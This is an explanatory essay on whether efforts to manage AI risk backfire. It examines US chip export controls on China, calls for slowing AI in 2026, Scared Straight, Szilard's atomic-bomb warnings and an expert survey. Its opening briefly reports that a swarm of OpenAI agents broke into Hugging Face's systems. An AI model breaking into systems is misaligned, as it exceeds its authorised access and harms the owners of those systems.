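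The largest change came in autumn 2026, when people inside the leading laboratories began asking for restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already paused some of its work after a swarm of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei called for a slower pace a few days after Pachocki, and the White House reached an agreement with AI companies that autumn.

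Events probably did more than essays to cause this response. Insiders could see that the break-in was real and that AI was speeding up its own development. But people who had worried for years were in a position to respond. Amodei's proposal for cooperation between companies resembles the one Hedley presented at OpenAI in 2017, and Kokotajlo had a forecast and a plan ready when senators wanted to hear from him. Without the earlier warnings, the response to the same events might have been slower or more confused, though nobody can check this.

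The race with China remained the main objection to slowing down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Vance had given nearly the same answer 16 months earlier. In that time the warnings had persuaded more officials that AI was dangerous, but many of them still thought falling behind China was more dangerous. Amodei's own essay on slowing down did not dispute much of this reasoning. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to secure its dominance.

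## Did US chip export controls backfire?

American officials acted on the fear of falling behind China long before Bessent voiced it. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train the most capable AI models and the machines used to make those chips. Critics say this pushed China to build up its own chip industry and get better results from less compute. If they are right, the United States will face a stronger rival than it would have without the restrictions.

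### The forecast and the rules

*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the economic historian Christopher Miller, traces the 2022 rules to a forecast that a country would need the most advanced chips to build and run leading AI systems. Officials had been following research on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. The forecast assumed that this tendency would continue.

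That forecast has held up fairly well. But policymakers also had to forecast how far Chinese AI would fall behind without the chips, which depended on how smugglers, Chinese engineers and the government in Beijing responded.

The forecast about AI was only part of the motive for the controls. Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department stressed China's military use of them. The United States had also been trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking since 2018, before AI became its focus.

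The rules now cover three main kinds of goods: AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100; chipmaking machines; and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The most advanced chipmaking machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, cost over $100 million each and come only from ASML in the Netherlands.

| Date | Change |
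|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Washington presses the Netherlands to block EUV sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and puts the technology company Huawei on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send it US technology |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some machines, and the United States bans chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the 2022 rules |
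| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it |
| 2025–26 | The Trump administration allows sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and later the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

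Companies have repeatedly found ways around the rules. The 2022 rules applied to chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, with a rate of 400, and the H800, with a rate of 300, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The Commerce Department banned both a year later. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

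### How cutting off a rival could strengthen it

The argument that the controls backfired has four steps:

1. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones, even if these are worse.
2. The sales pay for research, and the manufacturers improve with practice.
3. Programmers who have to use Chinese chips write and repair software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer.
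4. AI developers who are short of chips learn to build good models with less compute.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI for the fourth reason. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues more broadly that the controls have produced an independent rival industry, though it acknowledges that they gave the United States more time.

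Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, similarly predicted in March 2023 that China's chip industry would be "reborn" under American sanctions. Huawei had good reasons to say so whether or not it was true. It sells the main substitute for Nvidia's chips, it benefits from Beijing's support for domestic technology, and it would like Washington to think that sanctions are futile.

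All four steps could happen without making China better off overall. Suppose that China would have had C units of compute without the controls. The controls deprive it of M units of imports and lead its factories to make D extra units. They also lead its engineers to find methods that make each unit k times as useful. The controls have strengthened Chinese AI only if

k × (C − M + D) > C

Suppose export controls leave China with 60 units of computing power instead of 100. To make up the difference, its methods would have to be about 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If American companies copy those methods, China may still end up further behind them than it would have been without the controls.

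### Plenty of customers, too few chips

China has clearly begun replacing American AI chips with its own, which is the first step in a backfire. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%. A projection in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the domestic share at 50% in 2026. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

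Market shares can mislead, though. If a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and controls then cut the foreign ones to 15, the domestic share rises from 10% to 40% with no increase in domestic production.

Beijing also created some of the demand for Chinese chips. In January 2026 it moved to block imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had just approved for sale to China, and told companies not to buy it unless necessary. In April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. Beijing might have been less determined to favor domestic chips if the United States had never cut off supplies. But by 2026 relaxing the controls was no longer enough to win back Nvidia's Chinese customers.

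The second step has gone more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei nearly doubled its AI chip production in a year but remains far behind Nvidia. The last row of the table converts each company's chips into the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

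Huawei's compute output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, but American officials had expected even less. In 2025 Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate.

Huawei's output is also a poor measure of what Chinese manufacturers have learned, because many of its chips contain foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei before the scheme ended in 2024. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

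Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its current output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

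These figures allow a rough test of whether the extra production, D, has made up for the lost imports, M. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 3 million of them would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. Even on the unrealistic assumption that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, its production would not replace imports on that scale. China might have bought fewer than 3 million, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chip designer, but the difference is large.

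Satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia show the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could use, and from that how many chips the buildings held. Their estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

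The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. National totals are also hard to infer from single sites, since China could spread its chips across more sites. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

### The machines behind the chips

Restrictions on machines explain much of Huawei's difficulty. SMIC, which makes many of Huawei's processors, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would then have bought many more, Beijing would have invested more public money in it, and it would probably have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The blocked sale is documented, but the rest is one expert's judgement. Still, China has expanded very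 quickly in the market for older chips, where it could buy the machines it needed.

Even with money and eager customers, SMIC can't quickly overcome its lack of EUV machines. It has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC until at least 2030, and does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines before then.

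Restrictions on chips give Chinese manufacturers customers, but restrictions on chipmaking machines stop them from making enough chips to serve those customers. A backfire would have been much more likely if the United States had withheld chips but let SMIC buy the best machines.

However, China has been able to buy other machines. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade records from 2017 to 2024 to compare products the United States had restricted with products and destinations it had not. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 65% for Japan and 139% for the European Union, and most of it followed the 2022 and 2023 rules.

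These purchases gave Chinese factories more capacity, and some may have been made early to get ahead of restrictions by other governments. But the trade categories are broad and include older equipment, which can make many chips for cars and appliances but can't make processors that match TSMC's best.

### Learning to do without

Progress on software has been limited. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, which has improved for years as demanding customers found its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

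Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the third step could work. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will discover the faults, and many are willing to share technical details with Huawei because they publish their models anyway. They still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. If they switch, the change will be hard to reverse, because a company that has rewritten its programs for Huawei's chips has little reason to pay to move them back.

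The best evidence for the fourth step is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. It performed well enough to weaken the belief that Chinese companies couldn't compete without the best chips. DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay under the 2022 limit. Tencent, another Chinese company, built its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, saw Tencent's model as a sign that efficient methods were reducing the advantage the controls had given the United States.

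But developers everywhere were already becoming more efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that for 12 years the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That adds up to about a 262,000-fold reduction, most of it before the 2022 rules. Crediting the controls with DeepSeek's methods would require evidence that Chinese developers moved faster than this trend because they lacked chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money had never been.

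*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found more systematic signs of a shift. It counted how often programmers made their own working copies, called forks, of public software projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese projects gained an average of 0.143 extra forks per week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 per week for American projects. After 2022, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on methods that save compute.

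The difference was largest around export controls, which fits the theory that scarcity drove people towards open models they could run and adapt themselves. Jin and colleagues call this an association because other things were changing too. China had promoted open-source software before 2022, and ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October rules.

### Why the models are so close

China's compute shortage makes the small gap between Chinese and American models surprising. *US vs China*, a web page that collects statistics, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models. In early 2023, the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points, depending on the test. The smaller gap fits the lag of three to six months that graders of *Situational Awareness* found for Chinese open models in mid-2026.

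The gap between American and Chinese models shrank while the controls were in force, so the controls failed to keep Chinese models far behind. But they probably did not help to close the gap, because Chinese developers caught up partly by evading them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American resources these developers relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models, which they used for distillation. Without the controls, they would have had more of the Nvidia chips they were already going to great trouble to get.

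Smuggling may have supplied China with many restricted chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $40,000 each, a rough price for Nvidia's B300, that would buy 250,000 chips, equivalent to about 625,000 H100s, or about 70% of Huawei's output in 2026. The real figure could be much lower if smugglers charged a premium or the chips were older. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

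A shortage of chips may limit the number of people who can use a model more than it limits the model's quality. After releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted access for outside programmers, probably because it lacked the chips to serve them all. But AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, which suggests that many were in badly run data centres and that a shortage was not the only problem.

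In November 2026, Washington and American AI companies moved against chip smuggling, chip renting and the copying of model outputs. If these routes kept Chinese models close to American ones, the gap should now widen. If it doesn't, the argument that Chinese developers have learned to do without American chips will look much stronger. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites an American report that the gap could widen through 2027.

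### What happens to a firm that loses its supplier

Economists tracking individual Chinese firms have found evidence on both sides, mostly from older or narrower controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The government had proposed restricting 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

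Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell 89.5%. Their spending on research and development rose 49.1%, and their patent applications rose 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods as before.

This is good evidence that export controls can stimulate innovation in the country they target. But officials dropped products partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. Probably few of the goods were as hard to replace as an EUV machine.

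Studies disagree about whether being put on the US Entity List increases or reduces a firm's innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) followed companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, and found that those put on the list increased their patent applications and research spending. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned firms, and found that the sanctioned firms produced fewer patents, which were also cited less.

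The studies may have reached different conclusions partly because they covered different firms. In Cao and colleagues' data, the decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for firms that already held many patents. A company that depends on American colleagues loses their knowledge as well as parts. Huawei had a large research staff of its own, so it may be more like the firms in Zhang and colleagues' study.

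A firm can also become more inventive while its business shrinks. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared firms' accounts before and after they were added to the Entity List with those of other Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on the firms' ability to pay their debts, so most of them probably survived. The study could not determine whether some of the lost business had moved to new companies set up to avoid the list.

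None of these studies measured whether Chinese AI improved. The 41% increase in patent applications is a sign of effort and may eventually lead to better chips, but it doesn't measure computing power. The studies make it plausible that the controls made some Chinese firms try harder, but they don't show that China gained overall.

### What China would have done anyway

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national policy for the industry to 2014. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that favours the controls, argues that technological self-reliance was already Communist Party doctrine and so cannot be a response to the controls.

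Government spending only partly supports this. China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The fund was already growing before the 2022 rules, since its second round was 47% larger than its first. But the third round was 69% larger than the second, and even the second came after the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List. The fund is only one channel of state support, and three figures are too few to distinguish a long-standing plan from a reaction to US controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* concludes that the controls led China to redouble an effort it was already subsidising.

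FDD also leaves out the Chinese companies that buy chips. For years Beijing had wanted them to use Chinese chips, but they mostly bought Nvidia's, which were better. Once the controls banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and its weaker ones might be banned at any moment, private companies had their own reason to help Huawei succeed. In Liu and colleagues' study, too, the extra innovation was concentrated in firms the state did not own. The controls probably made Chinese chips more successful with Chinese customers than government policy alone would have.

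This matters most for the restrictions on chips. If the United States had restricted only machines, SMIC would still have lacked EUV, while Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for customers. If it had restricted neither, Huawei would have had stronger competition but much better factories. Critics often compare the present with a China that stayed content to buy from Nvidia, and that was never Beijing's plan. (Sorting out such alternatives properly takes methods that apply to every intervention, not only this one.)

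### Which goal, and by when

The controls have not backfired so far when judged by the officials' stated aim of keeping a large lead in advanced chips. Huawei is years behind Nvidia, mostly because of the restrictions on chipmaking machines. The controls have done much less to slow Chinese AI models. They may have delayed those models slightly or not at all, but there is little reason to think they have made them better.

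The controls have done the most damage to Nvidia's position in China. They have probably set back the goal of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. That was not the main aim in 2022, so for officials at the time the setback was a side effect. Preserving this dependence became an aim later. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes how supporters of looser rules under President Trump argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software than to push them towards Huawei's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar argument, and the company would profit from the sales.

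American companies have kept their customers outside China. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips in another country. It was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement. Losing Chinese sales also did not clearly leave American companies short of money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that companies affected by the 2022 rules increased their research spending and patent filings more than a comparable group did, though the AI boom may explain this.

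For people who mainly want to avoid an AI race, the result is harder to judge. A large lead can make it safer to slow down, as in the race models. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely restrain its own developers only if China is also moving more slowly.

The controls may also have made Beijing more interested in competing. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for other purposes. If so, American officials may have been trying to beat China to a goal it was not pursuing. By treating compute as decisive, they could have persuaded China's leaders that it was. AI Frontiers suggests this may be why state-owned companies bought large numbers of chips that they hardly use, but describes the evidence as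 weak.

The answer may also change after 2030. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under different policies:

| Policy | 2030, if China struggles to expand chip production | 2030, if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with China renting American compute | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

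If the critics are right that strict controls would cause China to succeed where it would have struggled under looser ones, these estimates put the American advantage in 2030 at fivefold either way. Even a very strong reaction from China would therefore only cancel the benefit of strict controls by then. The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about Chinese factories and American enforcement, but they suggest that any backfire in compute would come in the 2030s, when China might have its own advanced machines and a large base of customers used to Huawei's software.

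How much that later risk matters depends on another forecast. If self-improving AI gives the first country to build it a decisive lead within a few years, a delay until 2030 could be very valuable, even if it leaves China more independent afterwards. If the benefits of AI spread gradually over decades, the United States may have given up lasting influence over Chinese computing for a temporary lead.

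## How can anyone tell whether an intervention backfired?

To judge whether the chip controls imposed in October 2022 backfired, people have to compare China today with how they imagine it would be without them. Judging the founding of OpenAI or the publication of *AI 2027* requires the same kind of comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers who study medicine or crime can run trials that randomly assign people to a treated group or an untreated control group. Because the groups are alike on average, the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. The history of AI has no control group, and trials in other fields show how badly people can misjudge an intervention without one.

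### A 94% success rate

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten teenagers out of crime. Delinquent and at-risk youths visited the prison, where inmates described life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, known as Scared Straight, reported that 16 of 17 visitors had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 other places in the United States copied the idea. A version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

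The documentary had no figures for similar youths who never visited the prison. Suppose 90% of the visitors stay out of trouble, compared with 95% of the others. The programme can then advertise a 90% success rate even though it has doubled the number of offenders among its visitors.

The trials suggest that something like this happened. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) found nine trials of such prison visits, run in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. They covered 946 young people, almost all of them male. *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2022), the same researchers' version of the review for Cochrane, a network that reviews evidence on health, pooled the seven trials with usable official records. The visits multiplied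 the odds of offending by 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.20 to 2.36.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the youths would have offended without the visit, an odds ratio of 1.68 raises that to about 53%, with an interval of 44% to 61%. Leaving out a trial with poor randomisation lowered the odds ratio to 1.47, and leaving out another that had lost track of many participants raised it to 1.96, so the result did not depend on either flawed trial. The trials are old, but later searches found no new ones that might overturn the result.

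Scared Straight is a clearer example of a backfire than any of the suspected cases in AI. Its organisers wanted less crime, but the visits led to more than doing nothing would have. The organisers had good reason to worry about these teenagers, many of whom had already broken the law, but they were wrong about the effect of the visits. The trials can't identify which teenagers would have stayed out of trouble without a visit. They measure an average over hundreds of people, whereas each suspected case in AI happened once.

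The programme continued despite the evidence. A follow-up film in 1999 reported that 10 of 12 participants had stayed out of trouble, again without a comparison group. In 2003 Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to arrange prison tours for pupils at risk. A later television show, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the most popular series in its channel's history.

To learn how common such harm is, researchers have to count the harmful programmes among all those tested, rather than rely on one notorious example. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) looked for harmful effects in 15 systematic reviews, which covered 574 studies. Any such count will include some false alarms. If none of 574 programmes had an effect, and each study used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 14 would still appear harmful by chance. The count could also miss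 real harm, because small studies often fail to detect it.

The rate at which crime-prevention programs backfire would also be a poor guide to AI. The suspected harm from a new AI laboratory comes mainly from competitors speeding up in response, and taking teenagers to visit a prison causes no such reaction. But in both fields, an inexpensive and well-meant plan for a real problem can make things worse, so its supporters can't assume that the worst outcome is wasted effort.

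### Before, after and because

Without a control group, comparing the world before and after an action doesn't show whether the action caused the change. Dates can sometimes rule out a cause. For example, the pause letter can't have led Musk to found xAI, because he founded it before the letter was published. In most cases, though, the action did come first, and it may or may not have caused what followed.

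A shared cause can also make a harmless action look harmful. When AI improves quickly, investors put more money into it and worried people do more safety work. Investment and safety work would then rise together even if safety work had no effect on investment. The same pattern could hide real harm or benefit, since nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the safety work.

Hindsight bias is another problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A critic who knows that OpenAI released ChatGPT and that Google rushed to respond may think OpenAI's founders should have foreseen exactly that in 2015. The best protection is to read what people wrote before the outcome, including the predictions that failed.

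### A case with open archives

The atomic bomb is a useful test of how much historians can settle from documents, because they have had decades to study them. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Germany living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hitting an atom could release more than one new neutron, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would grow. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret. In 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb, he helped write a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed.

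The researcher Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to check whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that several of his important predictions were right. He thought that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany.

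The historian Alex Wellerstein is less impressed by the 1934 prediction. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace that nobody then knew of a nuclear reaction that would behave as Szilard needed. Szilard was not thinking of fission, the splitting of an atom, which Otto Hahn discovered in uranium in late 1938. He planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks the patent looks visionary only to people who ignore the parts that were wrong.

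Szilard's patent didn't interest the military or keep the idea from anyone who mattered. His campaign to stop physicists publishing was more successful. He persuaded colleagues in several countries to hold back results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and MIRI reports that the publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

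One part of this secrecy may have hurt Germany badly. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on heavy water instead, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) thinks Szilard's intervention probably forced this choice. But Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have overlooked Fermi's paper as well.

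### Did the letter matter?

Scholars disagree much more about the letter to Roosevelt. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an essay in counterfactual history, treats it as the start of the events that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, and then to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ord writes that Szilard and two fellow physicists "played the largest role in getting US government involvement". Grace accepts that the letter led Roosevelt to create a committee on uranium, but found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

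*A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives the letter even less weight. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push came from Britain, where a similar group, the MAUD Committee, had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the American committee thought. It sent its report to Washington, where the American committee's chairman filed it away. The physicist Mark Oliphant then flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered, and helped to convince Vannevar Bush, a senior scientific administrator. Bush took control of the work, and by late 1942 it had become a programme to build bombs. The government spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, compared with $15 million over the previous three.

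Documents can show that an apparent chain of causes has a broken link, in this case a committee that produced reports instead of bombs. They are much less help in establishing what would have happened otherwise. Wellerstein suspects that some other part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would soon have set up a similar committee, but he grants that this one may have kept useful scientists from drifting into other war work. The archives can't even rule out that the letter delayed the bomb, since it created the committee whose chairman held up the British report for months.

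Records can also mislead because people had reasons to tell a particular story. After the war, the US government slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official account of the project. Wellerstein thinks this helped to justify the bomb, because Einstein was a famous pacifist, and that the story also suited Einstein because it made him seem more influential. Altman's tweet crediting Yudkowsky with a critical role in OpenAI's founding deserves similar caution, because a generous acknowledgement may overstate someone's influence.

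### Who else would have done it?

The history of the bomb also provides unusually good evidence about replaceability. In the six years before the news of fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of hearing the news. Szilard, who had been hard to replace in 1933, was therefore very easy to replace in early 1939.

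Without Hahn, someone else might have discovered fission only slightly later. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war that his colleague Philip Abelson would have found it within weeks. The best sign that someone was replaceable is that other people were independently close to doing the same thing. By this test, DeepMind's early investors look hard to replace, unlike a company that started selling a chatbot in 2023.

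The test works better for ideas than for organisations. Two physicists can discover the same fact, but another founder might have built a more or less careful laboratory than OpenAI. Even a short delay can matter. If Germany's early lead had been larger, a few months might have decided who got the bomb first.

Comparing similar cases is another way to estimate what would have happened. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected examples of people acting early against a new danger, including Szilard's patent. It assesses how well each example fits, whether the effort succeeded and, if not, how it failed. Choosing the examples is difficult because someone who compares AI safety with Scared Straight will expect harm, while someone who compares it with vaccination will expect benefit.

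Ord calls the development of the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one. Comparing them helps show what a bomb required. Germany had political support earlier than the United States did, and it had enough industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But it lacked the many outstanding scientists it had driven into exile. The five programmes were a poor control group, however, because they affected each other. The British report revived the American effort, Soviet spies copied from both countries' programmes, and Soviet scientists guessed what the Americans were doing when the names of prominent physicists vanished from the journals. AI laboratories that hire each other's staff and copy each other's products would be a poor control group for the same reason.

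### Did Szilard's plan backfire?

Szilard wanted to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme, but American scientists continued to fear a German one. Einstein's later regret about the letter makes sense only if the letter had an effect, which Wellerstein doubts.

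Ord judges the scientists both by what they knew at the time and by what happened later. He finds racing Germany reasonable given what they knew. It probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, because signs of American work encouraged the Germans a little, but it greatly reduced the danger of Germany having the only one. With hindsight the race looks less necessary, and the scientists' work helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner, mostly through spying. He concludes that they had real foresight and some notable successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall".

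The archives show that the patent achieved almost nothing and that the letter did not directly start the building of a bomb. But after some eighty years, historians still can't say whether the letter brought the bomb forward, delayed it or made no difference. Most AI company records are still private, and the best ones so far came out only because Musk sued.

### Seventeen people who should know

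A quicker method is to ask people who have watched events closely. In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. Several criticisms came up repeatedly:

| Criticism | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract theory and too little experiment | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the public | 6 |
| The three leading laboratories probably should not exist | 5 |
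| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Wrong to campaign for a pause | 3 |
| Neglected the public and government for too long | 3 |

The three laboratories were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to the three largest oil companies all having founders who were extremely worried about climate change. Adam Gleave went further and said of the community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

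McLean did not ask everyone about each criticism, so the 12 people who didn't call the laboratories a mistake may have agreed with that criticism, disagreed with it or talked about something else. Most of the criticisms are about waste or missed chances. Only the one about the laboratories clearly describes a backfire, in which the community worsened the problem it meant to solve.

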